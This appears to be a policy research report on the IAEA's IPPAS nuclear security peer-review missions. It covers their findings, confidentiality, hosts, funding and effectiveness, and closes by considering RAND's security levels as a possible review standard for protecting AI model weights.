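A suggestion is a useful addition or a better way of doing something. It can be based on the two lower tiers or on good practice in other countries. Australia divides nuclear regulation between two agencies, and the 2017 team suggested they write joint guidance on applying the threshold for unacceptable radiological consequences. States use such a threshold to decide how strongly to protect a site against sabotage.

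A "good practice" is one that goes beyond international obligations and recommendations and is worth copying elsewhere. One of the five good practices the team found in Australia was a "no alone zone" function in the site's electronic access system. As the name implies, it is meant to stop anyone from being alone in a sensitive area, and the team valued it as protection against disloyal staff.

These labels are a poor guide to urgency. Bayer thinks some suggestions could matter more than some recommendations, and he wants teams to assign priorities. The guidelines are not quite consistent, because their foreword reserves recommendations for matters that could affect security directly. Under the stricter definitions, a dangerous flaw may produce only a suggestion if no top-level text covers it. This is especially likely in computer security, because the top-level texts cover it only briefly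 and the module takes its detailed questions from technical guides and industry standards. Six of the nine improvements the 2017 team proposed on computer security were suggestions.

Counting findings is not much help either. The 2013 mission to Australia made nine recommendations and 23 suggestions and identified eight good practices, according to DFAT's *IAEA IPPAS mission to Australia*. The 2017 mission made four recommendations and 15 suggestions and identified five good practices. Bayer considers comparisons between countries "rather meaningless", because the totals depend on how many modules and sites a mission covers and on how open the host is. A government that shows its reviewers more is likely to receive more recommendations and suggestions.

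### From the draft to the final report

The host sees the report before the team leaves. The experts first discuss a working draft with their counterparts, who can correct misunderstandings and comment on the wording. Bayer says the host usually has 12 to 24 hours to review it. The report can include photographs and diagrams only if the host agrees.

The team then completes its draft and hands it over at an exit meeting, where the leader presents the results to senior officials. The host has four weeks to send consolidated comments. The technical officer finalises the text in consultation with the leader, and the agency sends it to the government through official channels.

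The host comments twice on a report about itself. The guidelines give it no right to remove a finding, but they do not cover what happens if it objects to one. Because the process depends on goodwill, some criticism probably ends up milder than the experts' first wording.

### Who may see what

The rules on information protect the host at every stage. The host government decides what sensitive material the team sees. Each outside expert signs a confidentiality undertaking for the IAEA, and the host can ask for a separate declaration. Field notes and draft chapters come under the host's security rules. Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects all sensitive material and destroys or returns it. The experts will still remember some of what they saw, so the host has to rely on the commitments they signed and on its own choice of team.

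The agency gives the host one copy of the final report and keeps another for any later work with that country. Only IAEA staff who need the report may read it, and the agency gives no part of it to anyone else without the government's express permission. These promises seem to influence governments. In the IAEA's *How the United Kingdom Seeks to Enhance Nuclear Security*, a British official says that the participants' commitments to confidentiality made his country "very happy" to welcome two missions.

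With the host's consent, the IAEA adds examples of good practice from a mission to a database that member states can access through designated contacts. In 2023 the database held 40 examples on computer security. It does not include the weaknesses that teams have found.

The public usually learns only that a mission took place, when, and who led it. The announcement about Bangladesh also included a few general findings. The team found commitment and openness, but parts of the regulatory system were at an early stage, and the country needed to build up its nuclear workforce. Nuclear Engineering International's account doesn't describe the guards, barriers or computers at either reactor. A host can publish more. Australia released both its reports with sensitive passages removed, and Canada, Hungary and the Netherlands have also published theirs.

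### Follow-up missions

The host's authorities handle most of the recommendations themselves. If they need help, the agency can arrange training, advice on new laws or assistance with upgrading a site.

The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission three to five years later. It is normally shorter than the original, and the agency tries to send some of the same experts. The team asks what the host has done about each recommendation and suggestion, whether it has evaluated the changes, and what difficulties remain. The team also considers whether the threat, the law or the site has since changed. The host can add new subjects, as Australia did in 2017 with a newly built nuclear medicine facility.

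A follow-up also requires an invitation. Bangladesh hosted its first mission in 2009, and sixteen years passed before the next.

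## Which states invite missions, and why?

By the end of 2024, 63 countries had hosted IPPAS missions, roughly a third of the IAEA's members. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) counts 108 missions, six of them in 2024. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of nuclear policy, names Bangladesh and Kenya as hosts in 2025. It was Kenya's first mission. If those were the only missions that year, the total reached 110 missions in 64 countries.

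| Date | Missions so far | Host countries |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 63 | 40 |
| October 2016 | 74 | 46 |
| 25th anniversary, about 2021 | 96 | 57 |
| End of 2024 | 108 | 63 |

The October 2016 figures come from Nilsson and colleagues and include a review of the IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. According to the IAEA, 22 of the 96 missions held by the anniversary were follow-ups. Fewer than a third of the other 74 had therefore led to a follow-up, although some were too recent to be due for one.

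A few countries invite missions repeatedly. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews nuclear security in Japan* reports that Japan hosted a mission in 2015, a follow-up in 2018 and a third mission in 2024, which visited the Mihama power plant. Switzerland hosted a mission in 2018 and later a follow-up that covered all five modules, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### Hosts without nuclear sites

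Many hosts have no nuclear plants. In Zambia, which hosted the hundredth mission, the team visited a cancer hospital. The IAEA reports that the team in Kuwait saw a Gamma Knife, a machine that treats patients with radiation, and that the team in Rwanda visited a thermal power station that uses radioactive sources for measurement. In Lebanon, according to the IAEA, the experts visited a store for radioactive sources, hospitals in Beirut and an industrial company.

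These sites need protection because a thief could use a strong radioactive source to contaminate a city block, but nobody can make a nuclear bomb from one. The uranium and plutonium that could go into a bomb are in 22 countries, so the total of 63 host countries is a poor measure of how much of that material foreign experts have reviewed.

Hiroshima Prefecture sees a clear split between the Western countries in its survey, which increasingly accept missions, and others that have never hosted one. The United States, Japan, Finland and the Netherlands all hosted missions in the five years the survey covers, and Iran and North Korea did not. But the survey concentrates on countries that matter for nuclear policy, and many recent hosts outside that group are in Africa and Asia.

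Governments have been at least as willing to accept advice on catching smugglers. Another IAEA service, the International Nuclear Security Advisory Service, reviews how countries deal with nuclear and radioactive material that has escaped official control. The IAEA reports that 72 countries had hosted it by the end of 2024, even though it started six years after the first IPPAS missions. One reason may be that its experts don't need to examine the defences of a nuclear site. Another is that every country has borders to watch, while most have no nuclear sites.

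### The nuclear-armed states

The United States and China, two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, have both asked for missions. They are also home to most of the leading AI developers.

By October 2016, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all hosted missions and China had requested one, according to Nilsson and colleagues. Russia was then the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had done neither. An IAEA list of missions includes one to China. The United Kingdom has hosted two.

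Nilsson and colleagues do not mention a mission to India, Israel or Pakistan, but their count of nuclear-armed hosts covers only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the omission is weak evidence that these three have hosted none. North Korea has not joined the physical protection convention, and Hiroshima Prefecture records no mission to the country in the past five years.

Some of these governments take part in the IAEA's nuclear security work in ways that don't require them to let foreigners examine their own sites. According to the IAEA, Russia hosted an international course on designing protection systems for radioactive material in July 2024, and Pakistan hosted an international workshop on the design basis threat that December. Pakistan also gave money to the agency's nuclear security fund that year, and a Russian regulator served on the Bangladesh team in 2025.

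### What the United States opened in 2024

The 2024 mission to the United States shows how narrow a review can be while the host still earns praise for openness. The United States announced its request at the 2022 conference on the amended convention, and the team arrived almost two years later. It worked in Washington and Albuquerque from 26 February to 8 March (IAEA, 2024). Kathleen Heppell-Masys of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited led eight colleagues: an IAEA official and experts from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The mission was the country's second, after one in 2013.

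The hosts were the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The team reviewed the national nuclear security system and the physical protection of a facility for critical experiments at Sandia National Laboratories. In these experiments, scientists bring together just enough nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction and use the results to check their calculations. The facility also provides training in nuclear safety.

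The IAEA announcement does not mention a visit to a commercial power plant, though the United States has more power reactors than any other country. The announced scope also does not include transport, radioactive sources or computer security, all of which Switzerland's follow-up covered. Weapons sites would have been outside the convention in any case.

The team concluded that the United States has a robust nuclear security regime and made recommendations and suggestions for strengthening it. The head of the IAEA's nuclear security division called the mission an example for other countries and commended the openness of the authorities and the operator. The experts may well have been right about the national system, since they could study its laws and procedures directly. But one research facility provides little evidence of how well operators protect the rest of the country's nuclear material.

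### What hosts hope to gain

The most obvious reason to invite a mission is to get advice from people who do the same job in other countries. Preparing for a mission can also be useful, as Australia's coordinator found.

Some governments also want practical help. The IAEA says it can follow a mission with training, technical support and closer assessments of particular parts of the national system. It also uses the findings in its Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plans, which set out each country's needs and guide the assistance it receives. In the year to June 2025, the agency was handling requests to strengthen protection at 30 facilities with high-activity radioactive sources in 12 states.

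The prospect of assistance can't fully explain why states invite missions. The IAEA reports that 93 states had approved plans by the end of 2024, so at least 30 of them had never hosted an IPPAS mission. Switzerland and Japan have each hosted more than once, though they give money to the nuclear security fund.

Nilsson and colleagues consider reassurance an important purpose of peer review. A country with a reactor near a border may want its neighbours and its own citizens to know that outsiders have looked at its security. However, Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that the usual brief announcement gives neither group substantive information about whether the national system works.

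A host can solve this problem by publishing part of its report, as Australia, Canada, Hungary and the Netherlands did. Hiroshima Prefecture, which describes publication as common practice, also names Finland, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. These eight countries are only about one in eight hosts.

A mission could also help a regulator get funding from its own government. A finance ministry might dismiss a request from the officials who would spend the money, but find it harder to dismiss the same request from a foreign team. This motive is an inference, but it would help explain why countries with many experts of their own still invite outsiders.

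### The summits and after

Governments also had a diplomatic reason to invite missions. At the third Nuclear Security Summit, held in The Hague in 2014, 35 states made a joint pledge called Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/869. The pledge was political, not legally binding, and included a commitment to make wider use of IPPAS missions, as Nilsson and colleagues note. Heads of government could also announce their invitations at the next summit, due in 2016.

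States kept inviting missions after the nuclear security summits ended in 2016. The IAEA completed 11 missions in the 23 months to October 2016, or nearly six a year, and another 22 in roughly the next five years, or about four and a half a year. The later period includes much of the pandemic, when the agency held fewer events in person. If it ran few missions during those months, its pace before the pandemic must have been close to that of the last summit years.

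The summits may have had a delayed effect. Eleven countries were waiting for missions in October 2016, which was three years of work at the IAEA's average pace until then. Some of those governments probably made their requests with the summits in mind.

The clearest slowdown came later, when the agency's total rose only from 96 at the anniversary to 100 in 2023. The pandemic is a more likely cause than the end of the summits. The annual number recovered to six in 2024. Hiroshima Prefecture lists two missions for 2025, which would be a low count but wouldn't establish a trend, because eight of the programme's first twenty years had only one or two missions.

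Other work that began at the summits has slowed. Governments set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group to continue it, but Hiroshima Prefecture found no public information on the group's recent activities or new members. Another summit initiative used to issue a newsletter on insider threats every year but did not publish one in 2025. IPPAS was probably less vulnerable because it existed long before the summits and has permanent staff in Vienna.

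### How many missions would be enough?

Few countries can expect a regular visit at the present rate. Nilsson and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a regular system would require about 20 missions a year, compared with an average of 3.6 a year since 1996. They found working research reactors in 56 countries and took that as the minimum number with a nuclear programme. Visiting each of them every five years would take about 11 missions a year. They also assumed that at least 100 countries had high-activity radioactive sources and that a tenth of these would request a mission in any given year, which adds another ten.

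The estimate is rough. Countries with reactors usually have radioactive sources too, so the two groups overlap and one mission could cover both. But the 11 missions for nuclear countries alone are nearly twice the six that the IAEA completed in 2024, and at least two of those six went to countries without reactors, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. At six missions a year, visiting all 56 nuclear countries once would take more than nine years, even if the agency went nowhere else.

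The estimate also excludes separate reviews of individual sites. Nilsson and colleagues counted more than 700 facilities that might be candidates for such reviews, in addition to transport. They therefore suggest that the IAEA concentrate on national systems and visit sites mainly as examples of how operators apply the rules. National authorities would do most of the checking at sites. This would make regular missions affordable, but outsiders would see even less of the guards, fences and alarms meant to stop intruders.

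### Experts and money

A larger programme would first need more people. By the anniversary, more than 240 experts from 40 countries had taken part in missions, according to the IAEA. Twenty missions a year, with five to nine experts on each, would have 100 to 180 places to fill. Some of those who served in the 1990s have surely retired, but even if all 240 were still available, each would have to serve about every other year or more often, usually on top of a full-time job.

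Nilsson and colleagues wrote that the number of qualified people was "nowhere near" what a much larger programme would need. They proposed an internationally accepted certificate for reviewers, with training at national nuclear security support centres. A certificate would help a host decide whether a reviewer it does not know is competent and can be trusted with sensitive information. In the short term, it might reduce the number of available reviewers, because experienced ones would have to qualify before they could serve again. The network of support centres had members from 71 countries in 2024, so reviewers would have places to train.

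Money is less predictable. The IAEA depends heavily on its Nuclear Security Fund, to which governments and other donors contribute voluntarily. The fund's annual allotments, the sums set aside for projects, have varied widely:

| Year | Allotment (million euros) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 |
| 2020 | 94 |
| 2021 | 23 |
| 2022 | 20 |
| 2023 | 48 |
| 2024 | 28 |

Hiroshima Prefecture is concerned that the allotment nearly halved in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2023 allotment was unusually high after donors gave generously to the agency's new training centre. The 2024 allotment matched that of 2019 and exceeded those of 2021 and 2022. The fund had 67 million euros in reserve at the end of 2024, though the agency was already using it for planned work in 2025.

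The conditions donors attach to their contributions may be a bigger problem than the total amount they give. According to the IAEA, it could use only 3.9 million euros of the 2024 contributions freely across its nuclear security programme. Donors had tied most of the rest to particular activities, and the agency could not move that money to projects that lacked funds. In January 2025 it was about 15 million euros short for projects to secure nuclear material and facilities. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in March 2026 that parts of the programme still had a significant shortfall, and asked other donors to give more.

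The fund supports far more than IPPAS. In 2024 the agency ran 157 nuclear security courses, workshops and schools, compared with six IPPAS missions. Even a large increase in donations might not produce more missions, because donors may prefer to pay for training or equipment, and the IAEA must still wait for governments to invite it.

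## Do the missions make nuclear sites more secure?

Missions have led governments to change their nuclear security rules, and a few published reports let readers trace those changes. There is much less evidence that the sites have become harder to rob or sabotage. No published academic study or audit appears to have measured this, and most of what is known comes from the IAEA or from governments that invited a team.

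### What the IAEA and its hosts report

In its 2025 account of the programme, the IAEA says that advice from missions has "led to tangible improvements in nuclear security systems worldwide". It gives no figures and names no site that improved. The agency keeps copies of the mission reports, so it is better placed than anyone to know whether this is true, but it is describing its own programme and outsiders can't check the claim.

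Petteri Tiippana, the head of Finland's nuclear regulator, wrote in an IAEA brochure that his country was using the findings of its 2022 mission to revise its Nuclear Energy Act. Finland had already hosted missions in 2009 and 2012. Because a mission involves so much work, the third invitation suggests that Finnish officials find the advice useful, though it is weaker evidence that Finnish sites are harder to attack.

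Follow-up missions should provide better evidence, but the public usually gets only a phrase or two about the results. In Switzerland, the follow-up team found "significant progress" on the 2018 findings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Hungary had made "commendable progress" since its 2013 mission, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes review of Hungarian nuclear security*. Neither account gives the number of recommendations or the number still open.

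Britain has disclosed even less. ONR confirms that the country hosted a mission in 2011 and a follow-up in 2016, which looked mainly at what Britain had done about the first team's advice. ONR does not describe the advice or Britain's response.

Security does not fully explain this silence, because a count of completed recommendations would not help an attacker much. When another IAEA team returned to Canada in 2024 to review nuclear safety regulation, the regulator, CNSC, announced that 12 of the 20 earlier items were closed (*2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*).

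### The Dutch missions from 2005 to 2012

The Netherlands has published the most informative account of a follow-up. It hosted missions in 2005, 2008 and 2009, and a team returned in January 2012 to check on the results. The government later released the summary and the national chapter of the IAEA's *Follow-up Mission Report*, which are still marked "highly confidential".

The three earlier missions had made 12 recommendations and 10 suggestions to the Dutch state. The 2012 team judged that the state had met nine of the recommendations and was implementing two more. It did not separately judge the twelfth, which asked for a design basis threat, but it counted a very similar recommendation from 2009 as met. The state had met seven of the suggestions and was working on the other three.

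Some of the changes in the Netherlands were substantial. The country had separated nuclear security policy from inspection and doubled the staff in both areas. The regulator had three full-time inspectors for security at nuclear sites and a fourth for radioactive sources. New security regulations had applied since January 2011, and a formal design basis threat since March 2011. The regulator had also introduced force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests a site's defences.

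At the Borssele nuclear power plant, the team found that a large upgrade of the protection system was almost complete. Staff and outside response forces had held extensive joint exercises to test it, and the visiting experts watched a security exercise. These exercises are the closest thing to evidence about performance in the published reports, but their results are not public. The plant might also have carried out the upgrade without a mission.

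In one case the visit itself seems to have sped up a change. The 2009 team had suggested that the state repeat its background checks on people with security clearance. While the 2012 team was in the country, the regulator reached an agreement with the screening authorities to allow this. Officials may have wanted progress to report to the team, even though its role was only advisory.

Other changes took years. The 2005 team asked for a design basis threat. A minister approved a working version in 2008, and the 2009 team asked the state to issue it formally. It took effect a little over five years after the first request. The 2012 team found that some sites were still not fully familiar with its contents or did not understand how to use it in their security plans.

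The team was also fairly generous in marking recommendations as "met". In 2005 the experts had asked for legislation to give guards more authority. Dutch law still did not allow contract guards to physically restrain intruders, so sites relied on delaying attackers until the police arrived. The 2012 team accepted this arrangement and marked the recommendation as met. It also marked as met a request for an independent body to re-examine how the state assessed protection systems, although the recorded response describes only new rules, more inspectors and exercises.

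The team leader, Joe Sandoval, had taken part in all three earlier missions, and other members had taken part in at least one. Their experience must have helped them see what had changed, but they were also judging, face to face with the host's officials, the response to advice they had helped write.

### The same problems in 2023

A new team visited the Netherlands in October 2023. The government published only a summary this time, the IAEA's *2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands*, which groups the team's advice under seven topics. Several of them resemble earlier findings:

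| Subject | Advice in 2005 | Position in 2012 | Advice in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's staff | Check whether there are enough | Numbers had doubled (met) | Evaluate whether resources are sufficient |
| Guards and armed response | Give guards more legal authority | Guards could not use force, and police came from off site (met) | Consider evaluating whether this response is reliable and effective |
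| Assessing protection | Have an independent body re-examine the method | New rules, more inspectors and exercises (met) | Develop clear objectives and measurable criteria where they are lacking |
| Sensitive information | Re-examine how the state classifies it | Licences identified what needed protection (met) | Consider more detailed requirements |
| Computer security | None recorded at national level | Regulations had no specific provisions | Strengthen regulations and guidance |

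The repetition does not prove that the earlier reforms failed, because a regulator with enough staff in 2012 could easily need more in 2023. The Netherlands was planning more nuclear power, which would increase the regulator's workload, and protection systems relied more on computers than before.

The advice on guards is harder to explain in this way. The 2023 team pointed out that stopping the sabotage of a reactor may require armed responders quickly. Many countries have concluded that they need some of these responders on site, and those that do not let private guards use force have posted police there. The Dutch agreement under which police provide armed response was out of date. Eighteen years after the first team raised the issue of the guards' powers, the 2023 team was still asking the government to consider whether the arrangement worked. This is also one of the few published findings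 that bear directly on whether an attack would succeed.

At least one earlier concern preceded, and may have led to, a large reform. In 2012 the team worried that the policy and inspection branches both reported to the minister responsible for nuclear energy, and recommended a review of the regulator's independence. The Netherlands later set up the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection as an independent organisation within the government. The 2023 summary mentions this change but doesn't attribute it to the mission.

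It is impossible to say how much of the other advice from 2012 the Dutch followed. The 2012 team made 14 new recommendations and 37 new suggestions, including those for individual sites. Because so much time had passed, the Dutch and the IAEA agreed to treat the 2023 visit as a new mission, and the earlier reports were outside its scope. The 2023 team received briefings on improvements over the years, but the published summary does not go through the earlier findings one by one.

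The Dutch government has promised to act on the 2023 advice. The junior minister responsible first told the lower house of parliament this in a letter in December 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2023). In her next letter, she said she wanted to finish acting on a separate review of nuclear law by the end of 2026, and to deal with the mission's recommendations at the same time where possible (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2024).

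### What the Dutch parliament heard about Petten

The 2012 report also shows how much a government's own account of a mission can leave out. The team found that the Petten Research Centre did not yet meet even the older edition of the IAEA's recommendations and fell short of Dutch regulations. It called for "additional urgent action" to protect the nuclear material there. It also wanted the operator to remove highly enriched uranium from one of the site's research reactors, but procedural difficulties were delaying the removal.

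The minister wrote to parliament that September. His letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012), states that the Netherlands had made good progress and met international standards. It does not mention Petten. He explained that all the new recommendations came from the IAEA's latest guidance, so a reader could easily conclude that the country only had to catch up with new rules.

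Someone who read only the letter would not have learned that a site with highly enriched uranium had recently failed to meet the older standard. A note to the letter does say that the mission's results were available for inspection at parliament's information office. He also reported that every nuclear site now had an approved security plan, so security at Petten may have improved in the seven months since the visit.

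The 2023 team visited the High Flux Reactor at Petten, according to the IAEA. The published summary gives no separate verdict on the site.

### How Canada acted on a recommendation

In October 2015, a team reviewed nuclear security in Canada using all five modules. It visited a power plant, a research reactor, a used-fuel storage site and a factory that processes radioactive substances. The team made 3 recommendations and 30 suggestions and identified 21 good practices, according to *Canada's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Mission 2015* (2016), a presentation by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator. By March 2016, the commission's staff had drawn up an action plan and proposed releasing the team's report.

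The Canadian commission published the IAEA's security report with some passages removed. Of the report's three recommendations, one called for a review of the commission's own resources and two dealt with computer security, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report*.

The commission had binding computer security requirements for nuclear power plants, and the team recommended that it consider extending them to other sites at risk, such as fuel factories. In 2021, six years after the mission, CNSC's *DIS-21-03, Cyber Security and the Protection of Digital Information* put forward possible requirements "in response to this recommendation". The commission still had no specific computer security requirements for fuel factories or uranium conversion plants at that point.

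The government registered new *Nuclear Security Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2025) on 30 October 2025, ten years after the mission ended. The CNSC lists the 2021 paper among the consultations on them.

The team had also doubted whether the Canadian standard for computer security at nuclear plants was comprehensive enough, and wanted the commission to review it. By 2021 the body that issues the standard was revising it, and the commission was involved.

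The Canadian case is good evidence that a government took a mission's advice seriously, but weaker evidence that the mission caused the new rules. CNSC's *Stakeholder Workshop Report* lists the mission as one of seven reasons for reviewing the regulations. The others include the growth of cyberattacks, new IAEA guidance and the amended convention. Even without the mission, Canada would probably have tightened its computer security rules eventually, though perhaps not for the same sites.

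Complaints at the workshops also help to explain the delay. Operators of small research reactors said that additional requirements, including computer security, would cost them money and increase their regulatory burden. A foreign team can make its recommendation in two weeks, but the regulator then has to consult the operators who will pay for the changes.

Hungary is a less certain example of openness. Nilsson and colleagues list it among the countries that published results about their national systems. But after the 2013 mission, Vigilance Security Magazine's *IAEA completes nuclear security review mission in Hungary* said the mission's report could not be made public because it contained security information about particular sites. Both accounts can be right if Hungary released only the national findings.

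The mission reports that governments publish are skewed towards laws, staffing and regulations, which are relatively safe to discuss. Governments are most likely to remove the passages on fences, guards and alarms, which would reveal more about whether a site could stop an attack.

### Good practices

The IAEA also points to the restricted database of good practices it set up in 2016, which had more than 500 entries by 2025. In 2023 the agency published 100 entries after removing details that could identify the hosts.

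Some of the published practices would make theft harder. One operator promptly disables the badges of staff who are on sick leave or long trips. One country has moved nuclear material into fewer places, so there are fewer to guard. Other practices are more modest, such as a pack of playing cards with 52 tips on safety and security. One site has prepared short instruction sheets for police officers arriving at an incident, so that they do not have to search through long documents.

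The agency calls the practices in the database "proven", but the published list contains no test results and does not record whether anyone else adopted a practice after reading about it.

The list's omission of weaknesses matters more. One entry praises a country for placing safety, security and safeguards within the same regulatory organisation. It probably comes from the 2012 Dutch report, which describes a good practice in almost identical words. The list leaves out the same team's finding that Petten fell short of international recommendations and Dutch rules.

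An anonymized collection of failures might be more useful to other countries. Nilsson and colleagues noted in 2016 that there was no way to share such findings without naming the host country, and suggested that the IAEA could extract them from the reports it holds.

### Sellafield, Doel 4 and Y-12

Serious security failures might seem to offer a simpler test, but the best-known cases are hard to interpret.

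Sellafield, in north-west England, stores most of Britain's civil plutonium. An IPPAS team visited it in 2011, during the first mission to include a review of computer security. The British regulator later prosecuted the site's operator for computer security failings that occurred between 2019 and 2023. The operator pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a court fined it £332,500.

A mission and a follow-up therefore did not prevent lasting problems at Sellafield, one of the most important nuclear sites in Europe. This does not show that the teams missed them, because the offences began about three years after the follow-up, and the public does not know whether the experts examined the site's computers or what they advised. The case also reflects fairly well on the national system, since the regulator found the failings and took the company to court. A team reviewing that system could have been right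 to praise it even while security at the site was poor.

Security incidents can lead to IPPAS missions, so a study that ignores the order of events could make the missions look harmful. In August 2014, somebody drained the turbine's lubricating oil at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, and the damage kept the reactor out of service for months. An IPPAS mission went to Belgium after the sabotage, but a simple comparison of countries would count Belgium as a host with a serious incident.

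The third case is the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. In July 2012 three peace activists cut through its fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. IPPAS missions do not cover weapons sites, so the break-in is not evidence against them, but it is a warning about reviews in general. Y-12 had guards, cameras and several fences, and would have looked well protected on paper, but the activists got through because equipment was broken and guards were used to false alarms.

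### Why the effect is hard to measure

Successful attacks are so rare that counting them is a poor way to tell whether missions work. Suppose there were 100 sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious attack in any year. On average, there would be about ten attacks in a decade. If missions halved the risk, there would be about five, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Real attacks on civil nuclear sites are probably rarer still, and governments may not announce all of them.

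Comparing hosts with other countries would not solve the problem, because governments choose whether to invite a team. A country that invites one may already take security more seriously than those that don't, which would make missions look more effective than they are. Another may invite a team because it knows it has security problems, which would make missions look less effective than they are.

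There is also no baseline. Measuring improvement would require testing how well a site could resist an attack before the mission and again afterwards, and IPPAS teams may not have the time or access to judge this even once. Publishing all the confidential reports might therefore still not show whether the missions make sites more secure.

Reforms that follow missions also have other causes. The Dutch reforms of 2010 and 2011 followed three missions, but the government was also preparing to accept the amended convention, and the IAEA was revising its recommendations. The Dutch regulator coordinated Europe's contribution to that revision, so it knew what changes to expect.

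Better evidence than statements of "commendable progress" could be gathered without revealing how to break into a nuclear site. The IAEA could publish totals, across all countries, of the recommendations that follow-up teams found completed, partly completed or untouched. A researcher with access to the reports could compare countries that had just hosted a mission with those still waiting for one, since both groups had requested a mission. National regulators could check whether sites did better in exercises after a visit. These methods would still leave some doubt.

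### The dispute over secrecy

Nilsson and colleagues make the strongest case for disclosure. They argue that a national review mostly concerns principles, procedures and regulations, and that this information is "with few exceptions, not confidential". Yet the IAEA gives the whole report its highest level of protection. They propose a standard template for telling the public much more after a mission while keeping sensitive details secret.

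Participants at a 2013 seminar in France, attended by most of the countries that had hosted missions, also proposed more access to results and findings. So some of the demand for access comes from the governments that the secrecy is supposed to protect.

Outsiders normally miss the specific problems a mission finds, as the 2023 Dutch mission shows. The IAEA's announcement praised the country's commitment to security and mentioned recommendations and suggestions only in general terms. The published summary, though only a few pages long, revealed an outdated police agreement, a lack of armed responders on site and weak computer security rules.

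The argument for secrecy is that hosts would show less without it. Tiippana describes the chance for experts to exchange information confidentially as a key benefit "not available elsewhere". A government that expected the press to report its weaknesses could steer the team towards its best sites, or not invite a team at all. Publicity also carries a security risk. Naming Petten as the weak site showed potential attackers where to look, unless the operator had already fixed the problems.

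This argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the invitations that governments would have withheld. The few countries that publish their reports provide some evidence against its stronger versions. The Netherlands invited another team after releasing the findings of its 2012 mission, and the new team praised the "outstanding cooperation and openness" of the staff it met. Australia has released the reports of both its missions. But these are stable democracies with well-funded regulators, and a government that fears embarrassment at home might react differently.

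The 2023 team's own account weakens the case for keeping everything secret. It described the international missions that the Netherlands hosts as "high-level" and said they generally do not have access to sensitive information. If so, much of what their experts write could be published without helping an attacker. Disclosing the weaknesses of particular sites could help one, but a host could wait to do so until the operator had dealt with them.

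Even a government willing to disclose findings may become more cautious. Dutch readers could use the text of the 2012 mission to follow the state's response to each of the 22 earlier national findings. In 2024 they received only seven topics, without the number of recommendations or the outcomes of the earlier ones.

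## What standard could reviewers apply to the protection of model weights?

Nuclear reviewers use the convention and the IAEA's guidance, but governments have not agreed on a text that a visiting team could use in the same way for model weights. The nearest substitutes are RAND's 2024 scale of security levels, a draft standard for the top of that scale, and commitments that AI developers have made to governments and the public. A visiting team needs a text that names the attackers the defences should stop and lists measures specific enough to check. Some of the substitutes do only one of these.

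### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a system at that level should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the security measures in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access logs, basic staff training |
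| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a check on the number of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, constant test attacks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights during use |
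| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes, ranked by a combination of money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. They then listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each method would be for each class to use against an average technology company. Each defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it protects against. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

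A review team could use RAND's lists of security measures to ask who can access the weights, whether anyone has counted the copies, and what physically limits the data leaving the building. But RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it accepts that a company may achieve the same protection by other means. Reviewers would therefore ask about a missing measure, but only sometimes make a recommendation.

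The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and wanted only small changes to SL3. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some insisted on and others considered unnecessary or unworkable. If a visiting team recommended that limit, the host could easily find an equally qualified expert to argue against it.

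SL3 is therefore probably the best starting point for an international review. It covers the criminals and insiders whom almost every government wants to stop, and most of its measures are standard practice in well-defended companies. But it would not cover the attackers who worry governments most.

### From a scale to a draft standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The following year, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a two-to-three-year programme to reach it. The White House would lead the programme, which would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and intelligence support. The government would start with small pilot data centres and move on to full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. American agencies would also attack the most important AI systems every quarter, using the methods a hostile state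 would use.

Nevo argues that companies will not do this alone, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. He wants the United States to be able to reach SL5 quickly, without deciding now whether it will need to.

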